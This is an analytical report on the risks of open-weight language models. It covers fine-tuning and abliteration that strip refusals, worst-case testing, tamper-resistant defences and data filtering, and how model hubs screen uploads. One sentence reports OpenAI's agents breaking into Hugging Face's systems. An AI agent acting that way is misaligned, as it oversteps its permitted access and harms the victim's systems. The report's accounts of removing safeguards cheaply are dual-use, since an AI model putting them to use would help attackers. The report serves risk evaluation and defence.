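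They counted only changes that lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the most "harmful" version of one model answered almost anything, but its score on the general test had dropped from 59% to 18%, so it was not much use to a criminal.

Even with the limit, at least one change raised each model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Harmless fine-tuning also raised the scores, though by less. In a smaller trial, a model with 70 billion weights reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for a related model with 8 billion, so size gave no protection. The scores measure how convincing the answers were, and nobody checked whether the answers would have worked.

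### OpenAI's test of its own model

These results show that a refusal rate measured on the published file is a poor guide to danger. Before it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI instead tried to make the model as dangerous as it could in biology and computer security, and then measured the result (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch.

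The researchers first trained a version of the model that almost never refused requests but kept its general abilities. They then trained further versions to be skilled in biology, using web browsing, and in computer security, using practice contests.

On one set of questions about biological threats, the published model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts, which is roughly 20%. Anyone who had tested only the published file would have concluded that it offered no help. The modified model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

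In computer security the training achieved little. The published model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training raised its score on professional-level contests by less than the margin of error, and the trained model solved nothing in simulated computer networks without hints. The team estimated that an attacker who kept retrying would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional contests. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but they would attract attention on a live system.

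OpenAI compared the results with a threshold it calls High, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Its closed model o3 was below that threshold. The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four further tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the modified model did not reach High, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

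The company also asked how much the release would add to what other open-weight models already offered, and judged the addition small. Wallace and colleagues did not modify the rival models in the same way, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's lead, which makes OpenAI's judgement more cautious. But the tests may understate how dangerous the model is in absolute terms. The team acknowledged that its training data were limited and its tools simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, although it let SecureBio take part in the testing.

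Few developers have followed. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Meta said that it had evaluated Muse Glimmer against its own safety framework for open-weight models, but this does not show what changes to the model, if any, it tried. In November 2026, Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open-weight models, and the social enterprise Concordia AI published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It calls for worst-case tests under adversarial fine-tuning before an open release. It also recommends that developers of open-weight models act at lower levels of measured ability, because they cannot add controls after release. The tests Z.AI publishes with its next models will show whether it follows the framework.

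### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers have tried to build refusals that fine-tuning cannot easily undo. One approach is to simulate an attacker's changes during training, so that the model learns to keep refusing after them. Developers often report that such defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Casper and colleagues found that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when other people tested them.

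Hossain and colleagues applied seven of these defences to three models each and attacked the resulting models at full strength. Most of the defences made almost no difference. The best, TAR, lowered one model's average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 and had no effect on the other two. A version of TAR published by its inventors did somewhat better in the worst case, but it scored about 18% on the general test, compared with 45% for the undefended model.

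The defences did better against a weaker attack. Hossain and colleagues limited the attack to 64 steps, with harmful material making up 2% of the training data, and tuned the defences against it. One defence, Booster, cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full attack, every tuned version still scored at least 0.82. Booster might therefore protect a model when a business fine-tunes it on customer messages containing a few bad examples, but not when someone sets out to remove its safeguards.

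Defences can also fail against attacks they weren't built for. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) found that defences designed against fine-tuning, including TAR, were weak against simple changes that involve no fine-tuning.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

A downloader cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. They used a list of keywords to flag suspicious documents. The strictest filter discarded every flagged document, between 8% and 9% of the total, while a milder version used a second program to keep some harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the filtered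 models did as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

The team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text. The models still had much less of this knowledge than the unfiltered one, and they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful subjects.

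Filtering failed when the prompt supplied the missing facts, because a filtered model could use a scientific abstract containing the answer as well as an unfiltered model could. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two defences complemented each other, but no combination withstood fine-tuning together with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find the right text may not need the model much. This is more convincing for a single fact than for a task that requires combining many sources.

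OpenAI got a less encouraging result when it roughly halved the amount of text in several biology datasets used for gpt-oss. The model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which had no such reduction. Halving the text is a much weaker measure than removing it, because a model can still learn a subject from 500 documents instead of 1,000. The two results are therefore compatible, and Casper and colleagues conclude that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers carry it out.

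Filtering also seems to work better against some dangers than others. Studies that removed rude or generally harmful text did not produce models that consistently resisted tampering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't depend on such knowledge. If they are right, filtering would do little against fraud, since a model that can write a polite letter from a bank can also write a fraudulent one. Filtering is harder still to apply to computer security, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

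### What a test can bound

Let D(b) be the greatest danger anyone can get out of a published model by using resources b (money, skill and data) to change it. Testing the unmodified file with ordinary prompts measures roughly D(0). D cannot fall as b rises, because an attacker can always leave extra resources unused. A low D(0) therefore does not rule out a high D($200), as the refusals of 2023 showed.

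A test at a budget b still gives only a lower limit for D(b), since the testers may have missed a better method. To treat the result as an upper limit, a developer has to assume that attackers have no more than b and use it no better than the testers did. OpenAI had some reason to make the second assumption because it used its own best training methods, but a hub that ran a standard set of changes on every upload would have less.

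The choice of b depends on who might attack. OpenAI set an upper limit by assuming an attacker who could not train a comparable model herself, which is sensible because anyone who could would gain little from downloading one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or motive to remove safeguards, but that highly motivated attackers are a concern. The choice should not be based on the average user, because one person can modify a model and share it. If one in 100,000 of gpt-oss-120b's monthly downloads led to a modified copy on a hub, 30 would appear every month. Once the first appeared, everyone else would only need to download it. Tse and colleagues add that the largest models need expensive computers to run, which limits this risk to attackers with substantial resources.

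Computing costs alone are a poor measure of an attacker's budget. O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. At an assumed $3 an hour per processor, that is about $100, or a ten-thousandth of a million-dollar budget. They concede that 10,000 fine-tuning steps is not many in absolute terms, and that someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands. They expect good training data to be the main obstacle, since the documents and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make. They did not measure how much worse an attack becomes with cheaper data.

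Even a well-chosen test budget goes out of date. If the cost of achieving a given result halved every year, an attack that cost $1 million at the model's release would cost $125,000 three years later. Someone may also publish data that was once hard to get, or build tools that let an old model do more. Repeating the test with newer methods would show whether the danger had grown.

The danger a model adds, compared with other available models, shrinks as stronger ones appear. OpenAI, for example, compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of mid-2025. But Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could together reach a dangerous level. Ten releases that each raised the best open-weight score by three points would raise it by 30, and each could pass a test that measured only what it added. A developer who later finds that the total is too high can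 stop releasing new models, but the old ones will still be on people's computers.

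## What the app store record implies for screening at model hubs

A developer cannot recall a published model, but a hub still decides which models it offers and promotes. Hugging Face, one of the largest hubs, lets anyone with an account publish a model without prior approval, much as Google's app store let developers publish apps in 2012. It relies mainly on scans, reports and removals.

### What hubs check now

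Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require anyone opening an account to be at least 13 and to give an email address, a password, a username and a full name. These details must be accurate, but the terms do not mention an identity document. Most models can be downloaded without an account, according to Clubic's *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*.

Hugging Face scans every change to a repository for harmful code, but it does not appear to test routinely how uploaded models behave. The scans also miss some harmful code. The models that got past the scanner with broken pickle files went unnoticed for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025). Hugging Face then removed them and improved the scanner.

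Hugging Face's content policy, dated April 2025, bans malicious code, non-consensual sexual content, and all sexual content involving minors. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, a record of the text, lists removal and account suspension among the penalties. One clause requires uploaders to reduce the risk that their model could generate child abuse or pro-terror material, though ConductAtlas labels this a duty on Australian users. Hugging Face's *Moderation* explains that reporting a repository opens a public discussion, which can warn other users but also lets the uploader see what revealed the problem.

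Some controls depend on the uploader, who can gate a model so that people must log in and request access, or choose a licence that forbids certain uses. The uploader can also add a "Not For All Audiences" tag, which makes visitors accept a warning first. These controls help honest developers, but a dishonest developer can leave them off.

Smaller hubs may check less. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared five hubs and found no public documentation of malware scanning for models that users upload to Kaggle, Google's data science site. Kaggle relies mainly on isolating the cloud computers where people run the models, which does not protect anyone who runs one on their own computer.

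### Which store measures carry over

| Measure | App store | Model hub | What carries over | What fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before publication | Inspects each app first | Scans for malware but publishes without waiting | Checks for ordinary malware | Reliable detection of backdoors |
| Review of updates | Inspects each new version | Scans each changed file | Comparing code and chat templates | Inspecting changes that users make at home |
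| Ban on a capability | Apple banned hot-patching bridges | Bans malicious code | Bans on code in weight files | A ban on fine-tuning |
| Limits on what later code can reach | Sandbox and permissions | Plain-data formats, control of hosted tools | Limits on tools the hub runs | Limits on a user's own computer |
| Scanning after installation | Play Protect and Apple's malware check | Rescans files on the hub | Rescanning with better methods | Scanning downloaded copies |
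| Revocation | Can block installed apps | Removes the repository | Stopping new downloads | Disabling existing copies |
| Account bans | Fees and identity checks raise the cost of returning | Closes accounts that cost little to open | Linking accounts to one another | Deterring people who can easily return |

A hub has one advantage over a store in testing, because an app may depend on its developer's server, as FomoPeek did, while a model in a plain-data format can run without one. The hub has the weights and the chat template, chooses the prompts, and can test on its own machines for as long as it likes. The main exception is an agent that fetches instructions from elsewhere while it works.

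Attackers can test the same files that downloaders receive. Some of the scanners Hugging Face uses are free, so an attacker can run them locally on a malicious file and change it until it passes. But open access also helps outside researchers. Malspark could scan millions of repositories without the hub's help, whereas nobody outside Apple can easily do the same for the App Store.

Reviewing updates should also work well at model hubs for the small text files that accompany a model. In November 2026, an uploader activated a trojan by changing a model's chat template. A hub that compared each changed template with the old one before releasing it would have had only a short text to inspect. Retraining is harder to review because it can change millions of weights at once, and those changes don't show what the model has learned.

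Model hubs would find it much harder to copy app stores' bans on capabilities. Apple could ban hot-patching bridges because few apps had one and honest developers could fix bugs through ordinary updates. Code loading is common in honest apps, but most could work without it, whereas fine-tuning is one of the main reasons to publish open weights. A hub could still decline to host some fine-tuned models, such as those that no longer refuse harmful requests.

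### Tools that run on the hub

Hugging Face also hosts Spaces, web pages where visitors can use a model without downloading it. The company's control here is closer to that of a phone platform's owner, because it can shut down a Space for everyone.

In July 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics reported that seven of nine highly ranked image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face would undress a woman in a photo after a simple request. It found signs that only 3% of nearly 500 Spaces checked the images they produced, and no signs that any checked the requests. IBTimes UK's *Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes* quotes AI Forensics' lead researcher as saying there were no safeguards at platform level. AI Forensics wants Hugging Face itself to filter prompts and screen images.

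According to Ubiratã Online's *Hugging Face sob fogo cruzado*, Hugging Face disputed the claim that it systematically fails to moderate and said the researchers' methods produced many false positives. It also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the platform was technically impossible. In a letter published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Margaret Hassan asked whether the company had tried, and what review tools received before becoming public.

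The company may be right that no single filter could handle every tool, since each can arrange its inputs and outputs differently. But an app store could instead require developers of image editors to include a filter, then test each editor with an artificial photo, as AI Forensics did. Testing 500 tools this way would be a small job compared with Apple's weekly review of 378,000 submissions.

### Removal and return

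A hub has no technical way to disable a downloaded model. Hugging Face's terms also give every user a perpetual and irrevocable licence to use and copy what others publish in public repositories. If an uploader closes her account, the company tries to delete her repositories within 90 days but does not delete other users' copies.

Code signing does not solve this. Hugging Face advises people to rely on uploaders they trust and on signed changes to a repository. Unlike an iPhone, which requires apps to be signed, a computer will usually load model weights whether or not they are signed.

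Account bans are weaker too. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* describes a campaign in November 2026 in which 175 Hugging Face accounts created 3,501 pages in one day to lead people to malware. At Apple's annual fee of $99, those accounts would have cost $17,325. Most dated from the previous year, so a rule that restricted only new accounts would have missed them. JFrog, the security firm that found the campaign, thinks the attackers expected each batch of pages to last a couple of days and prepared the next in advance.

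According to TechRadar's *Hugging Face platform hijacked to send out Android malware*, a fake antivirus app called TrustBastion fetched its payload from a repository on Hugging Face, a model hub. The operators changed the repository more than 6,000 times in under a month, which may have helped them evade scanners that look for known files. After Hugging Face removed the repository, another appeared with new icons and the same malicious code.

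### A modified copy from a new account

Most proposals for stricter screening are about the behaviour of models, not malware. Suppose somebody opens a new account and uploads a copy of a capable open-weight model with 30 billion weights, which she has fine-tuned for less than $200 to refuse almost nothing. The model's page describes it as a customer service assistant. The weights are in safetensors format, and the repository contains no scripts.

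Under Hugging Face's system, the model is public within minutes. It passes the malware scans because it contains no malware. If a user notices how it behaves and reports it, the company may remove it, but most people who notice will probably be pleased or indifferent.

Many such models are already public, and some are openly labelled. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, counted over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. Abliteration edits a model's weights to remove its ability to refuse, and a free tool called Heretic can do it in minutes. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used the links between models and their training data to find more than 11,000 models without refusals, including one with over 19 million installs. The study started from a small set of known examples, which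 suggests a hub could find many unlabelled copies without testing them all.

### Checks before every upload

Few people seem to want a hub to review every model as Apple reviews every app, but some proposals go in that direction. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) describes a way to screen add-on weights for image models at upload. The method checks the weights for signs that the uploader has specialised the model in child abuse imagery, which avoids the legal problem of generating such images to test for them.

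In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) make the best case for acting early. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 members, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. The count of 50 is broad, since only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. They argue that the EU's rules apply only after the harm and leave victims to find and report the images. They want rules that require app stores, hosts and payment companies to prevent abuse, and that also cover the misuse of open-weight models.

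*Evaluation without Generation* acknowledges that whoever screens models must first decide which abilities are unacceptable. The decision is easy for child abuse imagery, which almost nobody defends, but harder for the customer service model. A hub could send it 100 harmful requests and compare its replies with the original's. If the original refused 90 and the copy refused five, the hub would know that the copy refused less often but not why. A small business that had fine-tuned the original on harmless data might fail the check without having tried to remove its refusals. Some people also have good reasons to want a model that rarely refuses. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that models without guardrails can help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals.

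Looking for abilities that only further training would reveal costs much more. Casper and colleagues warn that tests involving tampering are expensive to run across thousands of models. The fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* cost roughly $100. At that price, attacking each of a million models once would cost $100 million, and larger models would cost more. Attacking only the 1,000 most downloaded would cost $100,000. A hub could therefore check popular models, as Apple could check the top of its charts, but this would miss a new account's model, which has no downloads yet.

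Rejecting the model would also achieve less than rejecting an app, because the uploader could publish the model elsewhere, or her users could remove the original model's refusals themselves with Heretic. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, is working to keep it available if hubs take such models down. He argues that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structure forever". Screening every upload is therefore more useful against specialised models, which take scarce data or skill to make, than against models that have only had their refusals removed.

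### Checks above a capability threshold

Other proposals would reserve scrutiny for the most capable models. CNA's *US House lawmakers release draft bill to prohibit state AI rules* reports that in June 2026 President Trump asked leading developers to voluntarily submit such models for government cybersecurity tests, which could take up to 30 days. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block releases. These proposals concern developers, but a hub could also reserve scrutiny for the most capable models uploaded to it.

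A threshold would focus most of the testing on a few models, while a student's small experiment stays free. But the threshold has to measure the right thing. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue or models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to Clubic's *Les États-Unis veulent pouvoir couper une IA jugée hors de contrôle*. If a hub used that $100 million threshold but counted only the uploader's own spending, the customer service model would fall short by a factor of 500,000, although it has nearly all the abilities of the expensive original.

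A hub would have to trace each model back to its original and apply the threshold to that. This seems feasible here, because light fine-tuning leaves most of the weights close to their old values. But holding back one copy protects very little if the original is already public, so the threshold matters most before the first release. The Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the ability to stop their most powerful systems, which is impossible once strangers have downloaded the weights. Taken literally, the Act might prevent open releases above the threshold.

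### Checks by the developer

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests that developers give auditors full access before release, or release a model to progressively larger groups. Z.AI's framework also makes the developer responsible for worst-case testing. The developer knows the model best and can act while withholding it would still make a difference. One thorough test could also cover thousands of later copies.

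*Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, describes how the developers of this Swiss open model tested abliterated versions alongside the ordinary ones for malicious uses before release. They gave access to outside specialists, including a cybersecurity company for hacking and Spiez Lab, a Swiss federal laboratory, for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. The developers' safety and security lead then made a recommendation that informed the release decision.

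The weakness is that few developers have reported such tests. A developer also has a stake in the result, and an app store would be unlikely to let app developers certify their own apps as safe.

If the original model's developer tested versions without refusals, the new account's copy probably adds little danger, even though nobody has examined it. If the uploader also trained the copy on rare data, the developer's tests may not cover what it learned. If nobody tested the original without refusals, a rule that relies on the developer's tests offers no protection.

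### No gate and fast takedown

Hugging Face's position is closest to leaving uploads open and removing what turns out to be harmful. Irene Solaiman, its head of public policy, told TechCrunch's *Equity* podcast that the hub has to be permissive towards contributors. Clubic reports that open platforms could restrict publishing to verified members or check developers' profiles, but this would make it harder for independent researchers and amateurs to take part. Solaiman fears that open source might become less open just when it has gained so much public support.

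Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports part of this argument. After OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, Western closed models could not help it analyse the attack because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own machines. The case shows that defenders need capable models they can run themselves, but not that a hub has to publish every modified version unchecked.

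Model hubs also need to remove malware quickly. A fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list within 18 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). Even if attackers inflated its download count, its place on the list promoted it to users. The five malicious models that Malspark found gained 379 downloads in their last two days on the hub.

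If the customer service model spread at that rate, removing it after 48 hours would leave about 380 downloaded copies. The United States and Britain now require platforms to remove non-consensual AI-generated intimate images within 48 hours. That deadline makes sense for an image, which does more harm as more people see it, but a model does its harm on the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

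Removal works better against malware than against models that people want. Users who discover a trojan have no reason to share it, so the attackers have to publish it again themselves. But 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that when the model-sharing site Civitai banned such models under pressure from payment companies, its users organised to save them and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Any of the 380 people who downloaded the customer service model could also upload it again.

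Hugging Face could keep publishing open to everyone but check models before they appear on its trending list. The list is short and the company controls it, so the checks would take modest effort. They would probably have stopped the fake Privacy Filter from reaching first place, because the harmful script was in the repository for anyone to read. They would do little about the customer service model, because its users can find it through a link in a chat group.
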